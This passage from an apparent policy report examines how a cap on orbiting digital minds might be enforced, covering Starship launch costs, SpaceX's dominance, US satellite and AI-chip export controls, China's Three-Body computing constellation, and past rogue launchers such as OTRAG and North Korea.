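- about $75,000 at the public price of a dedicated Falcon 9 flight, which Turyshev's figures put at roughly $3,400 per kilogram;
- about $2,200 at $100 per kilogram, which SpaceX hopes to beat with Starship.

Someone who wanted to run ten minds in orbit could use almost any country's rocket, and would pay less than $5 million even at the Indian price. Launching a million minds would take around 150 Starship flights, or about 3,800 flights of the Indian rocket with the load it carried for OneWeb, which is more than India can fly at any price. A few large launch providers could therefore enforce a cap in the millions or billions by refusing launches, but this would do little to stop a wealthy person determined to run a handful of forbidden minds.

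### How much Starship could lower the price

Starship's cost depends mainly on how many times SpaceX can fly each stage. Forethought assumes that the booster costs $60 million to build and the upper stage costs $30 million. It divides each stage's cost by the number of flights it makes, adds the cost of operations and repairs, and divides the total by the payload. If each stage flies ten times, a launch costs $6 million for the booster, $3 million for the upper stage and $5 million to operate. That is $14 million for 150 tonnes, or $93 per kilogram.

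| Reuse of Starship | Flights per booster | Flights per Ship | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | $475 |
| Booster only | 10 | 1 | $228 |
| Full, early | 10 | 10 | $93 |
| Full, comparable to Falcon 9 | 25 | 25 | $51 |
| Full, very durable | 100 | 100 | $19 |

The drop from $228 to $93 per kilogram matters most, because orbital computing becomes competitive with computing on Earth between those prices. Forethought estimates the cost of building a gigawatt of computing and running it for five years. On Earth this costs $36.8 billion to $42.5 billion, depending on the power supply. In orbit it costs $48.2 billion if launches cost $250 per kilogram, and $35.0 billion at $100, provided engineers also make the hardware somewhat lighter. The computing equipment accounts for $25.6 billion in every case.

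Turyshev is more sceptical. He finds that an orbital data centre can compete only if building and launching the satellite costs a total of $250 to $1,000 per kilogram, excluding communications and operations. Cheap launches would use little of that budget, but satellite makers would have to build far more cheaply than they do today. If he is right, cheap satellite factories may become as scarce as cheap rockets, and a regulator could monitor the factories too.

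Starship had flown 11 times when Forethought published its estimates in May 2026, and SpaceX has moved quickly since. Starship first reached orbit on its fourteenth flight, on 28 September, and released 26 Starlink satellites. One of the booster's 33 engines and one of the Ship's six shut down early, and SpaceX cut the planned ten-hour mission to just over three hours (Boyle, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*, 2026). The fifteenth flight lasted 22.5 hours and ended on 14 November, when a launch tower caught a returning Ship in its mechanical arms for the first time (Aviation Week, *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch*, 2026). SpaceX called off the booster catch on that flight (*SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*, 2026).

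SpaceX had caught three boosters of an older design and reflown two of them, according to *Starship Flight 15* (David, 2026). It has not yet flown a Ship twice. The next flight, expected in December, will use a new booster and a new Ship, and launches from Florida may not begin until February (Lausson, 2026, *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship devait marquer un tournant*). Starship is therefore still in one of the first two rows of the table. Elon Musk says it is two to three years from flying every hour, which would be more than 8,700 flights a year, about sixty times what regulators allow.

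### SpaceX as launcher, satellite operator and AI developer

SpaceX runs Starlink, a network of more than 11,000 satellites, and holds the licence for Starmind, the planned million-satellite data centre. It has also owned an AI laboratory since acquiring xAI. If a population cap relied on launch companies to turn away unlicensed computers, SpaceX would have to police its competitors and itself.

OneWeb and Amazon's broadband network compete with SpaceX but already rely on its rockets, according to Tokos (2026) in *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution. Tokos also reports that the AI company Anthropic has expressed interest in orbital data centres through a partnership with SpaceX, and that Google was in talks with SpaceX to develop them.

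SpaceX could keep a competitor out of orbit by charging it a high price, without refusing to launch its hardware. The figures in the table are SpaceX's own costs, and it can charge customers whatever they will pay. Suppose it launches its own data centres at $93 per kilogram and charges a rival $1,000. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the rival pays about $36,000 more for each kilowatt, which exceeds the $25,600 that Forethought allows for the computing equipment. The rival could not compete, and it would have no refusal to appeal. Under a population cap, SpaceX could end up hosting nearly all the permitted minds in orbit because nobody else could afford to.

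The FAA has no clear legal ground for blocking a satellite because of what it computes, but a private launch company can usually decline a customer whose business it dislikes. If SpaceX refused to carry mind-hosting computers, its policy would take effect long before Congress could pass a law. But the policy would depend on the judgement of SpaceX's managers, who could change it whenever they decided to enter the business themselves.

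In the Swarm case, a broker and a foreign space agency both handled the satellites, and either could have asked for a licence. SpaceX launches its own Starlink satellites without an outside broker or launch company, so that check is missing. The government would have to carry out any inspection of SpaceX's own data centres.

Competition law offers some remedies. Lawyers for satellite and rocket companies met the Justice Department's antitrust division in 2024 to discuss whether SpaceX was abusing its power. Lennighan (2024), in *SpaceX accused of forcing spectrum-sharing deals*, thought the affair might lead to calls for separating launch businesses from satellite businesses. A milder rule would make SpaceX offer every customer the terms it gives its own satellite division. Either remedy would make launches fairer, but cheaper launches for rivals would also leave regulators with more operators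 of orbiting computers to watch.

### Whether one large company is easier to regulate

A regulator could more easily count the computers launched by one company than by twenty. Starship flies from a few sites, and every flight needs an FAA licence. SpaceX is also an American company with assets and staff in the United States. It has sold shares to the public since June 2026, so a serious breach of the law could cost its investors a great deal. If Congress required a count of the computing capacity on every Starship, SpaceX would struggle to conceal a launch because the rocket is 124 metres tall.

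The government would find it hard to punish SpaceX because it relies on the company's launches. Within three days in October 2026, SpaceX launched cargo to the space station for NASA and a classified payload for the Space Force, according to Spaceflight Now headlines. NASA plans to test a Starship lunar lander in orbit in 2027 and hopes to land astronauts on the Moon in early 2028. An agency that grounded SpaceX for exceeding a population cap would also ground its own government's missions. Tokos adds that several agencies share responsibility for satellites and coordinate poorly, so a company with this much influence faces no single regulator with comparable influence.

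Because the government depends on launch companies, a broad threat to block launches is hard to believe, but a narrow one could still work. The FAA could hold back one shipment of data-centre satellites while allowing everything else to fly, and NASA would lose nothing. Russia could refuse more broadly because Roscosmos was a state corporation whose leaders were willing to lose a customer. American officials would be ordering a private company to give up revenue, and would face lobbying and lawsuits from the first day.

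A single dominant launcher is therefore better suited to counting minds than to enforcing the limit. The count is still useful, because no one can tell who has exceeded the limit without a reliable total. But the country that regulates the launcher would control the count, and other countries would have to trust that country's figures.

### How long the concentration will last

Forethought estimated that Starship's closest competitors were three to five years behind it. China's Long March 9, designed to lift 150 tonnes, may first fly between 2030 and 2033. Blue Origin has announced a larger New Glenn, perhaps for 2027, that would carry more than 70 tonnes. In October 2026 it said it would add launch pads in Florida and fly much more often. But it shelved work on a reusable upper stage, and Forethought sees no way for it to match even a partly reusable Starship on cost without one. Europe,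 Japan and India are not developing anything comparable.

Customers have reasons to support new suppliers even when they cost more. Eutelsat, the French company that agreed to merge with OneWeb in 2022, has booked ten launches for its next satellites with MaiaSpace, a French start-up that had not yet flown a rocket, according to Behind the Black's *German rocket startup Isar Aerospace wins launch contract from Astroscale*. OneWeb lost 36 satellites to one launch company and reportedly faced a demand for its frequencies from another, so Eutelsat may well regard the extra cost as insurance. Small rockets like MaiaSpace's will give more choice to anyone launching a few powerful computers, though they cannot carry a large data centre.

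SpaceX's hold on heavy launches is strongest now, when there is almost nothing in orbit for a population cap to limit, and it may start to weaken just as the cap becomes useful. Forethought expected orbital data centres to become competitive between 2029 and 2031, and by then Long March 9 may be close to its first flight. Forethought also describes how SpaceX could prolong its lead by building data centres at an initial loss while it has no cheap competitor, and by securing orbits and suppliers before others arrive.

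To use this period, a government would need its rule in place before about 2030, while one country's law still covers nearly all cheap heavy launches. If Long March 9 succeeds, two countries instead of one will have to agree on any limit for large data centres. Two is still few enough for a treaty, but China would have to want the limit too.

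## Export controls on satellites and AI chips: the case of China

China makes its own rockets, satellites and AI chips, so it can put a computer in orbit without American permission. American payload reviews do not apply to such a launch, but export controls might, since they cover foreign projects that use American technology. From 1999 the United States used these controls to keep satellites with American parts off Chinese rockets. Since 2022 it has also used them to limit the AI chips that China can buy.

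### How commercial satellites became munitions

In 1988 the Reagan administration agreed to let Chinese rockets, which were cheap, carry American-built satellites. Accidents in 1992 and 1995 destroyed two satellites built by the American company Hughes. In February 1996 a new Chinese rocket carrying a satellite from another American company, Loral, veered off course just after lift-off and crashed near a village, killing at least six people. Insurers wanted an independent inquiry before covering more flights. Loral led a group of Western engineers who reviewed the Chinese investigation, and their comments went to China without a State Department licence.

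A US House committee led by Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that Hughes and Loral had helped China make its rockets more reliable, and that the same knowledge could improve its missiles. Congress had already passed a defence law in October 1998 that moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's export rules, where they had been since 1996, to the State Department's much stricter rules for weapons. Learn Export Compliance's *Satellites and Spacecraft Shift from USML to CCL* notes that Congress tightened the rules on satellites even though the main violations by Loral and Hughes concerned rocket technology. Loral settled its case for $20 million in 2002. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled theirs for $32 million in 2003.

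The weapons rules covered much more than finished satellites. An older version of the list, reproduced in ASRC Federal's *US Munitions List Category XV*, includes satellite fuel, test equipment, the hardware that attaches a satellite to its rocket, and all technical data for launch support, "without exception". A European company that used one listed American part needed US government approval to send the whole satellite to China.

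Loral built a satellite called Chinasat 8 for a Chinese operator but never received permission under the export controls to deliver it for launch on a Chinese rocket. The satellite spent years in storage before another company bought it and launched it on a European Ariane 5 in 2008.

### Satellites built without American parts

European manufacturers saw a market in customers who wanted cheap Chinese launches. The French-Italian company Thales Alenia Space sold a version of its main communications satellite that it described as free of parts controlled under American arms export rules. Chinese rockets launched several of these satellites, including Chinasat 6B in 2007 and Eutelsat's W3C in 2011.

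The strategy failed in 2013, when the State Department found that an American supplier, Aeroflex, had wrongly classified some of its electronics as uncontrolled. Thales Alenia had bought the parts in good faith, and some had flown on Chinese rockets. Aeroflex agreed to an $8 million penalty, and Thales Alenia stopped selling the satellites as free of controlled parts. Even a manufacturer trying to avoid American components could not be sure it had succeeded. A regulator looking for AI chips should expect similar trouble, because a satellite contains thousands of components and their paperwork can be wrong.

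American manufacturers blamed the controls for a steep loss of business. The Economist reported in 2008 that their average share of the commercial satellite market had dropped from 83% before 1999 to 50% afterwards. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade body that wanted looser rules, counted only exports and reported a fall from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. American companies almost certainly lost some orders because of the controls, but these before-and-after comparisons do not show how many, because other conditions changed too. Demand for communications satellites collapsed after the telecoms boom ended in 2000, and Europe's manufacturers had merged into stronger companies.

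The controls kept American-built satellites off Chinese rockets and, for several years, deprived China of most of its foreign launch customers. They did not prevent China from improving its rockets or learning to build communications satellites. In 2007 China launched a satellite it had made for Nigeria, and in 2008 one for Venezuela. China could now sell a satellite and a launch together, with no American parts in either.

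### The partial reform and the ban on China

In a defence law of January 2013, Congress let the President remove commercial satellites from the weapons list. The Commerce Department took over most of them through *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014), issued by its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Under a companion State Department rule in the Federal Register (2014), help with fitting a satellite to a rocket and investigating a failed launch, the kind of help Loral had given, stayed on the weapons list.

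The reform barely eased the restrictions on China. The 2013 law forbids exporting American satellites and their parts to China, or sending them there for launch, unless the President grants a waiver. Wolf, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department during the reform, listed a "policy of denial" for applications involving China in his guide to the new rules. American export law ignores a small share of American content in most foreign products, but it makes no such allowance for satellite parts going to China, so a single controlled part still brings a foreign satellite under the ban.

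Launching from a ship does not avoid the ban either. The Bureau of Industry and Security revised its controls on space equipment in a rule that took effect in October 2024 (*Export Administration Regulations*, 2024). *Commerce and State Modernize US Space Related Export Controls* explains that sending equipment to a launch platform in international waters now counts as exporting it to the country that owns, controls or uses the platform. China launches some rockets at sea, and the rule treats its platforms like launch sites on Chinese soil.

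### Why a launch is not an export

Under American law, launching a satellite full of AI chips from Florida is not an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* begins its list of exempt activities with "Launching a spacecraft, launch vehicle, payload, or other item into space". The rules for weapons contain the same exemption in eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*. Neither exemption excludes AI chips.

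The exemption comes from the launch statute. CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes* gives the pre-1998 wording, which already provided that a launch does not by itself make a payload an export. Export controls exist to keep technology away from certain foreigners, and a satellite that stays under American control is harder for them to reach in orbit than on the ground. For a population cap, however, the launch itself matters because it puts the hardware out of officials' reach.

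Sending a satellite abroad before launch is an export, and so are some transfers after launch, even though nothing moves from one country to another. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, an American exports a commercial spacecraft by transferring its registration, control or ownership to a person in, or a national of, a country in Group D:5. This group contains about two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China. A parallel rule from the bureau covers sellers outside the United States, so a foreign buyer cannot freely pass the satellite on to a Chinese company. For the few satellites still on the weapons list, transferring registration or control to any foreign person is an export, wherever the satellite is, according to CustomsMobile's *Special controls on vessels, aircraft and satellites*.

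For an ordinary American data-centre satellite, the rules work as follows:

| What the owner does | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| Launches it from Florida | No |
| Ships it to New Zealand for launch | Yes |
| Ships it to a Chinese launch platform at sea | Yes, to China |
| Sells it in orbit to a Brazilian company | No |
| Sells it in orbit to a Chinese company | Yes |

Not every export needs a licence, and companies can send many goods to allied countries under standing exceptions. The sale to Brazil matters most for a population cap, because an operator might use such a sale to escape the cap. American export law would restrict the satellite's sale only if the buyer came from an embargoed country, though the seller might still need permission to share technical data.

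Export controls would also be hard to apply to digital minds that operators upload after launch. Sending software out of the United States can be an export, but section 734.18 exempts unclassified software that stays encrypted from sender to recipient, if the sender meets certain security standards and does not intend it to be stored in an embargoed country. An operator could therefore send an encrypted digital mind to its own satellite without an export licence. The operator might need a licence if it then gave a foreign customer the decrypted software.

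Congress could amend the launch exemption so that launching more than a stated amount of computing counts as an export, which BIS would have to approve. It has already made one narrow exception, for the customs treatment of payloads that pass through foreign-trade zones. But a direct launch permit would suit a cap on launched computing better, because BIS licenses goods according to who will receive them, and here the sender and the recipient would be the same American company.

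### What American chip controls measure

AI chip controls have an advantage over payload review because they already define computing capacity in numbers. Since October 2023 the main test has been "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. For Nvidia's B200, at 16 bits, the score is:

2,250 × 16 = 36,000.

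The strictest category begins at a score of 4,800, or lower for chips with high performance for their area. At 16 bits, that is 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. On Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, a chip just under the limit could run one mind at 30% of human speed, and four such chips could run it at full speed. The threshold makes large AI systems expensive to build but does not keep individual minds from running, so a population cap would have to count weaker chips as well.

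American policy on chip sales to China has changed several times. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and in July it reversed the decision. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200, which scores about 15,800 on the government's measure. In January 2026 BIS began to consider applications for chips of that class case by case, subject to conditions that included testing in the United States and a cap on volume relative to American sales. It continued to presume against exporting faster chips such as the B200.

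These conditions could be useful for a cap. If BIS can require testing before a sale, it could also require buyers to report any chips they later send to orbit. But the reversals show that an administration can trade the controls away for revenue or diplomatic concessions.

Two bills in Congress would extend controls on chips beyond the point of sale. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to fit advanced chips with a way to verify their location. It focuses on smuggling, so it would do little about a chip that an American company legally launches from Florida. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let the government control foreigners' use of American chips over a network. This would suit orbital data centres better because it depends on who is using the computer rather than which country it is in.

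### China's orbital computers

China's best-known orbital computing project is the Three-Body Computing Constellation, begun by Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou. Its first 12 satellites went up on a Long March 2D rocket in May 2025. China in Space's *ADA Space Eyes Launching 2,800 AI Satellites* describes the project as a joint effort with ADA Space, a satellite company from Chengdu. ADA Space also counts the 12 satellites as the first group in its own programme, Star Compute, so adding the two programmes' totals would count those satellites twice.

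EHangzhou's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026) puts the combined speed of the first 12 satellites at 5 quadrillion operations per second. Zhejiang Lab plans about 100 satellites by 2027 and about 1,000 by 2032. China Daily's *China launches space computing satellite constellation* (2025) gives the constellation's final target as 1,000 quadrillion (10<sup>18</sup>) operations per second. A Starship full of B200 chips would have about seven times that computing power.

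ADA Space has since added far more computing power than Zhejiang Lab's first satellites had. Deng (2026), in *China launches eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network*, reports that a rocket from the private company LandSpace carried eight ADA Space satellites to orbit on 14 October 2026. ADA Space plans about 1,000 satellites before 2030 and 2,800 before 2035, with 2,400 for running AI models and 400 for training them. Test results published in November, in 智通财经's *国星宇航(06935)公布星算计划02组AI智算星座的第三方在轨测试情况* (2026), put the programme's total at about 50 POPS (quadrillion operations per second). One satellite accounts for 32 POPS, measured in 8-bit operations.

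The total therefore rose about tenfold while the number of satellites less than doubled. A register that counted only satellites would not have recorded most of the increase.

The constellation is still small, with enough computing power for about 25 minds at human speed on Carlsmith's middle estimate. This assumes that all of its 50 POPS was measured at 8 bits. AI chips usually perform about half as many 16-bit operations as 8-bit ones, so 50 POPS would be equivalent to roughly 25 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second. One Starship could carry enough B200s to run nearly 300 times as many minds.

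### Models that arrived after the satellites

The uses of the first Three-Body satellites have changed several times since launch. Zhejiang Lab mainly intended them to process images in orbit, because satellites collect far more data than they can send down. 蒋, 宁 and colleagues (2026) report in *三体计算星座* that the constellation detected a fire in north-western China during routine photography in November 2025. In February 2026 three satellites together mapped frozen bodies of water. By July the constellation had received 20 AI models, including one with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for analysing satellite images.

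The same satellites also run general-purpose software. ADA Space announced in November 2025 that it had installed Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In March 2026 an AI agent called OpenClaw used the satellites to control two robots on Earth, according to China in Space's *AI Constellation Successfully Tasks Robots on Earth From Orbit* (2026). A person gave the agent spoken commands, the satellites computed what the robots should do, and the robots received the instructions through enlarged antennas.

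OpenClaw did not exist when the satellites were launched, so a payload reviewer in May 2025 would not have learned about it even from an honest list of every planned program. A digital mind could likewise be uploaded to the same computers after launch.

ADA Space's October satellites have gone further by training a model in orbit. One of them updated all the parameters of a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 for 45 minutes and 33 seconds without a break. This was a demonstration, on a tiny scale compared with the model's original training. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, and engineers usually estimate the work at six operations per parameter per token:

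6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 6.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

At its full advertised speed, the satellite could have performed about 8.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations in the session, and it would need about 79,000 such sessions to match the original training. Someone hosting minds would mostly run finished models, which takes much less computation than training them.

### Whose chips are in orbit

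At least one Chinese computing satellite has a publicly known chip supplier. On 24 July 2026 a Three-Body satellite reached orbit with a graphics processor from MetaX, a Shanghai company. 汪 and 盛 (2026), in *双星发射！三体计算星座加速组网*, quote a partner company's executive, who calls this a key step in taking China's own AI hardware into space. The satellite shared its rocket with four others, each from a different customer (上观新闻, *太空多了颗“上海芯”！力箭一号“一箭五星”发射成功，国产GPU算力入轨*, 2026).

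ADA Space's announcement does not name the chips in its fastest satellite. About 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would match the advertised speed, and at 700 watts each they would draw around 11 kilowatts, close to the 10-kilowatt class of the satellite's cooling system. But Chinese processors could reach the same speed in larger numbers or with more power, so an outsider could not tell from the published figures whether American chips had reached a Chinese satellite. BIS could find out only from sales records, an informant or an inspection that China allowed.

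Some Chinese writers think American controls matter less in space than on the ground. 老谭 (2026), in *中国星上AI芯片，必须走自己的路*, argues that satellite chips need radiation resistance, low power use and a long life more than the smallest possible transistors. Chinese factories can make chips with 28-nanometre technology, which is more than a decade old, without the most advanced foreign machines. He also claims that Chinese spacecraft carry almost no AI processing. That was hard to defend in June 2026, because the Three-Body satellites had by then been running a language model for seven months.

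His argument works for a satellite that detects ships or clouds, which needs only a modest chip. It is much weaker for hosting large numbers of minds, because older chips use more energy per operation and every extra kilowatt in orbit needs more solar panels and larger radiators.

### Whether chips or rockets limit China more

A simple formula shows how chip quality and rocket capacity combine. If a rocket lifts *M* kilograms of data-centre satellites, each watt of computing requires *m* kilograms of satellite, a chip performs *e* operations per joule of energy, and one mind needs *c* operations per second, the number of human-speed minds per launch is:

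*N* = *M* × *e* / (*m* × *c*).

LandSpace's Zhuque-2E, the rocket that launched ADA Space's October satellites, can lift four tonnes to a 500-kilometre orbit that passes over each place at the same local time, according to Yicai Global's *China's LandSpace Sends 10 New Satellites Into Space* (2026). At Turyshev's estimate of 40 kilograms per kilowatt, one flight could carry 100 kilowatts of computing. That would power 80 B200s at 1.25 kilowatts each, enough to run about 180 minds on Carlsmith's middle estimate. If the chips needed ten times as much energy for the same work, a flight could carry only 18 minds, and China would need ten times as many launches to match the original total. Chip controls can therefore also make China's rockets less useful.

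NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a University of Virginia study, names China's limited launch capacity as one of the main obstacles to the Three-Body project and adds that Chinese licensing rules slow companies down. Forethought suggests that, worldwide, chip production may become a tighter limit than launch capacity once Starship flies often.

Whether rockets or chips limit China more depends largely on the scale of the project. A gigawatt of orbital computing would need about 800,000 processors at Cowboy Space's ratio and would weigh about 40,000 tonnes on Turyshev's figures. Launching it would take 10,000 flights of the Zhuque-2E, which LandSpace recently flew twice in 29 days, or about 270 flights of the planned Long March 9. Rockets are therefore the tighter limit for any large project before the 2030s. After that, getting 800,000 good chips may become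 harder than launching them, especially if data centres on the ground need the same chips.

Neither limit is tight for small projects. China in Space reports that ADA Space sought a rocket for its next group of 14 satellites, with a total mass of three tonnes, which a Zhuque-2E could carry with room to spare. The company had finished five of them by 13 November, according to IT之家's *国星宇航“星算”计划 03 组卫星下线、近期择机发射，目标 2800 颗算力卫星组网* (2026). China could equip these satellites with a tiny part of its chip supply. Chinese companies also have a growing choice of rockets. The first three launches of computing satellites described here used rockets from three different suppliers, and in August 2026 LandSpace's larger Zhuque-3 became the first Chinese rocket to reach orbit and land its first stage for reuse.

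China also has reasons to keep pursuing orbital computing even when it costs more than computing on the ground. NSDPI cites a 2025 estimate that China was using only 20 to 30% of its data-centre capacity, and concludes that the Three-Body project mainly serves military and strategic purposes. Zhejiang Lab presents the project as a resource for science and disaster response, and the same satellites could serve both sets of purposes. If the government values them for military reasons, higher chip prices will not deter it much, and it will be reluctant to let foreign inspectors look inside them.

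### Where to enforce a population cap

A government can record a chip when it leaves the factory, months or years before anyone builds it into a satellite, which leaves more time to investigate a suspicious buyer than a launch review does. But the manufacturer may not know then that the chip will go to space. A buyer can order a thousand chips for a data centre in Malaysia and decide a year later to launch some of them. A launch reviewer sees the finished satellite, with a named operator, a planned orbit and a power system that limits how many chips can run.

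Production of advanced chips is also more concentrated than rocket launch. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the smallest features on the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. No company dominates the launch of small satellites to the same degree, although SpaceX may soon do so for large data centres. Older chips are harder to control because many companies can make them, and China is trying hard to replace the foreign suppliers it still depends on. The satellite controls encouraged a similar effort, which eventually succeeded.

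Smuggling AI chips is much easier than hiding a rocket launch. A person can carry several chips in a suitcase, whereas anyone with the right sensors can detect a launch. A government that lost track of a chip might still find it at the launch site, if the country hosting the site agreed to look for it.

Customers around the world already own millions of AI chips, so a new limit on sales would take years to affect the total. Orbit contains very little computing by comparison, so a launch rule adopted in the next few years could count almost every powerful orbital computer from the beginning, if China took part.

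Regulators cannot use either control to distinguish hosting minds from other uses, because the buyer can change the software after any check. Manufacturers could build meters into their chips that report how customers use them. These would work in orbit as well as on the ground, but they would raise the usual privacy objections, and someone would still have to define which programs count as minds.

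A cap that covers minds everywhere would have to begin with chips, since most computers will remain on Earth for years. Launch sites could then record which chips leave Earth. An operator would list the serial numbers of the chips in its satellite, an inspector would check a sample, and the regulator would move those chips from the ground total to the orbital total. Without these launch records, a company could launch its chips and report that they had worn out.

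The United States could impose this on its own companies and, through conditions on chip sales, on some foreign buyers, but not on a Chinese satellite with Chinese chips launched on a Chinese rocket. Washington might offer China better chips in return for an honest count of its orbital computers, but the offer loses value as Chinese chips improve. Stricter export controls would make the offer more attractive at first, but they would also give China more reason to develop chips good enough that it doesn't need the offer.

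## Launching outside the rules: OTRAG, North Korea and Iran

China can launch without American permission because it has its own rockets and is too powerful to coerce. Since the 1970s, a private company and two much weaker states have also tried to reach orbit against the wishes of stronger governments. The company, OTRAG, never succeeded, but North Korea and Iran have orbited payloads of at most about 300 kilograms.

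### OTRAG's test range in Zaire

The West German engineer Lutz Kayser founded OTRAG in 1974 to sell cheap launches. Reason's *African Deception* (1978) describes his rocket, a bundle of identical tubes made from ordinary steel pipeline and filled with diesel oil and nitric acid. Volkswagen windscreen-wiper motors opened and closed the valves. About 600 investors had put in $26 million. Kayser planned to lift ten tonnes to low orbit by 1981 and to charge $7 million to $15 million a flight, compared with the $25 million NASA expected a Space Shuttle launch to cost.

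Kayser hoped to sell mainly to governments in the developing world, which either could not afford NASA's rockets or preferred not to depend on them. At the time, a government that wanted a reconnaissance satellite had to ask the United States or the Soviet Union to launch it, and neither liked having such satellites outside its control. Kayser said he would launch them for anyone. OTRAG therefore threatened an arrangement much like the one a population cap would need, in which the few states with rockets decide what everyone else may put in orbit. Robert Poole, who wrote the Reason article, thought this threat explained much of the hostility to OTRAG. He supported the company and advised a project to create a "Space Freeport".

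In March 1976 Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, leased OTRAG a huge area of bush until the year 2000. The contract gave the company "full and complete power in the territory", exempted its staff from Zairian law and obliged the government to remove any residents OTRAG wanted gone. A *Jeune Afrique* article, translated in the US government's JPRS series *Translations on Sub-Saharan Africa*, gives a rent of $37.5 million a year plus a share of revenue. But Poole says Zaire was to receive only 5% of launch revenue, or perhaps $6 million a year. President Mobutu would also get a free reconnaissance satellite. He was nearly bankrupt and had hostile neighbours, so even the lower figure was attractive.

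OTRAG's first rocket flew in May 1977 and reached 10 to 20 kilometres, depending on the account. Another crashed within seconds in June 1978, in front of Mobutu and a German television crew.

By then several governments opposed the company. The Soviet Union photographed the range from two satellites in July 1977 and, according to Jeune Afrique, leaked the contract soon afterwards. East Germany complained that OTRAG was helping West Germany evade the post-war agreements that forbade it to make long-range rockets. Angola feared that the rockets were aimed at its capital. American officials were unsure what to think, and the CIA's *West German Rocket Firm OTRAG* (1978) shows that Secretary of State Cyrus Vance had asked the agency to find out what the company was doing.

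The evidence that OTRAG was building weapons in Zaire was weak. Poole pointed out that the rocket's fuel could explode if left in the tanks for long, so a crew would have to fill them just before firing, in view of enemy satellites. But Angola had no way to be sure, and a rocket powerful enough to reach orbit could also hit a neighbouring country's capital.

West Germany had no law on private launches, so it had no launch licence to withhold. The magazine Stern, in JPRS's *Near East/North Africa Report* (1981), reported that Bonn instead promised Mobutu more development aid if he expelled OTRAG. Closing the range was also a condition of Zaire's reconciliation with Angola. The tests stopped in August 1978, and Zaire had cancelled the contract by April 1979.

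### A second host in Libya

OTRAG then looked for somewhere else to launch. It approached Indonesia and Brazil, but Brazil's president turned it down around the time of a visit by the West German chancellor. According to Stern, Libya gave the company $1.5 million to move there in 1979 and signed a secret agreement with it in January 1980.

Stern alleged that Kayser had promised Libya missiles able to carry nuclear warheads. OTRAG denied having a military programme, but American and European intelligence agencies found that Libyan officers were running much of the operation. In December 1981 the company announced that it had stopped work in Libya, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *German rocketmaker halts operations in Libya*.

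OTRAG's work in Libya may have continued after the company officially left. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes the departure as a formal withdrawal under pressure from Bonn, and cites reports that Kayser stayed until the mid-1980s and that tests continued until 1987. Bonn had less influence in Libya than in Zaire because Libya had oil money and did not need German aid. When OTRAG closed in 1987, the Libyan government kept the company's equipment.

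The company never assembled an orbital rocket. Its longest reported flight, in March 1981, covered about 300 kilometres. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a rocket's greatest range is

*R* = *v*² / *g*,

where *v* is its speed when the engine stops and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A range of 300 kilometres requires about 1.7 kilometres per second. A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.8, so OTRAG had reached little more than a fifth of the necessary speed and less than 5% of the energy per kilogram. *The dictator's rocketeer* (2025) concludes that government opposition did as much as technical failings to defeat Kayser. Perhaps so, but he had a great deal of engineering left to do.

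OTRAG found two permissive hosts, and diplomats took about two years after each agreement to stop the work, at least officially. That was fast enough because OTRAG was still developing its rocket, but a company with a working rocket could put a computer in orbit long before then. The governments that opposed OTRAG also had an unusually strong motive, because they feared nuclear missiles. They might not spend aid money to prevent a launch that broke the rules only by carrying too many minds.

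### North Korea and the Security Council

Governments put pressure on OTRAG's hosts one at a time, but the United Nations Security Council has banned North Korea's launches outright. In Resolution 1718 of 2006, which followed the country's first nuclear test, the Council told North Korea to suspend its ballistic missile programme. In Resolution 1874 of 2009, it demanded that the country stop "any launch using ballistic missile technology", and in Resolution 2270 of 2016 it clarified that the ban applies even if the rocket is called a satellite launcher. Resolution 2270 also bars other countries from technical cooperation on such launches.

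North Korea answers that every state has the right to explore space peacefully. It joined the Outer Space Treaty in 2009, and Article I leaves space free for all states to use. But under the United Nations Charter, a state's obligations to the Security Council take priority over its other treaties. This gives supporters of a population cap a legal route they would otherwise lack, because a binding resolution could forbid any state, even one that had rejected the cap, to launch unlicensed mind-hosting compute. The resolution would need the consent of all five permanent members, including the three leading launch states, the United States, Russia and China.

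A binding ban hasn't stopped North Korea from launching satellites. The country made nine known attempts to reach orbit between 1998 and 2024 and succeeded in December 2012, February 2016 and November 2023. The first of these satellites weighed about 100 kilograms by North Korea's account. South Korean officials put the second at about 200 kilograms and the third, a spy satellite called Malligyong-1, at about 300.

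North Korea launched its spy satellite Malligyong-1 after two failed attempts in the same year. Kim (2023) reports in *North Korea says its 2nd attempt to launch a spy satellite failed* that the country's space agency responded to the second failure, in August 2023, by immediately announcing another attempt for October. That launch took place a month later than planned. In May 2024, a rocket with a new engine exploded soon after lift-off. Work on large engines continues. Zwirko (2026), in *North Korea appears to have tested ICBM engine as Trump sought a meeting with Kim Jong Un*, describes satellite images of an apparent test of a long-range missile engine in November 2026.

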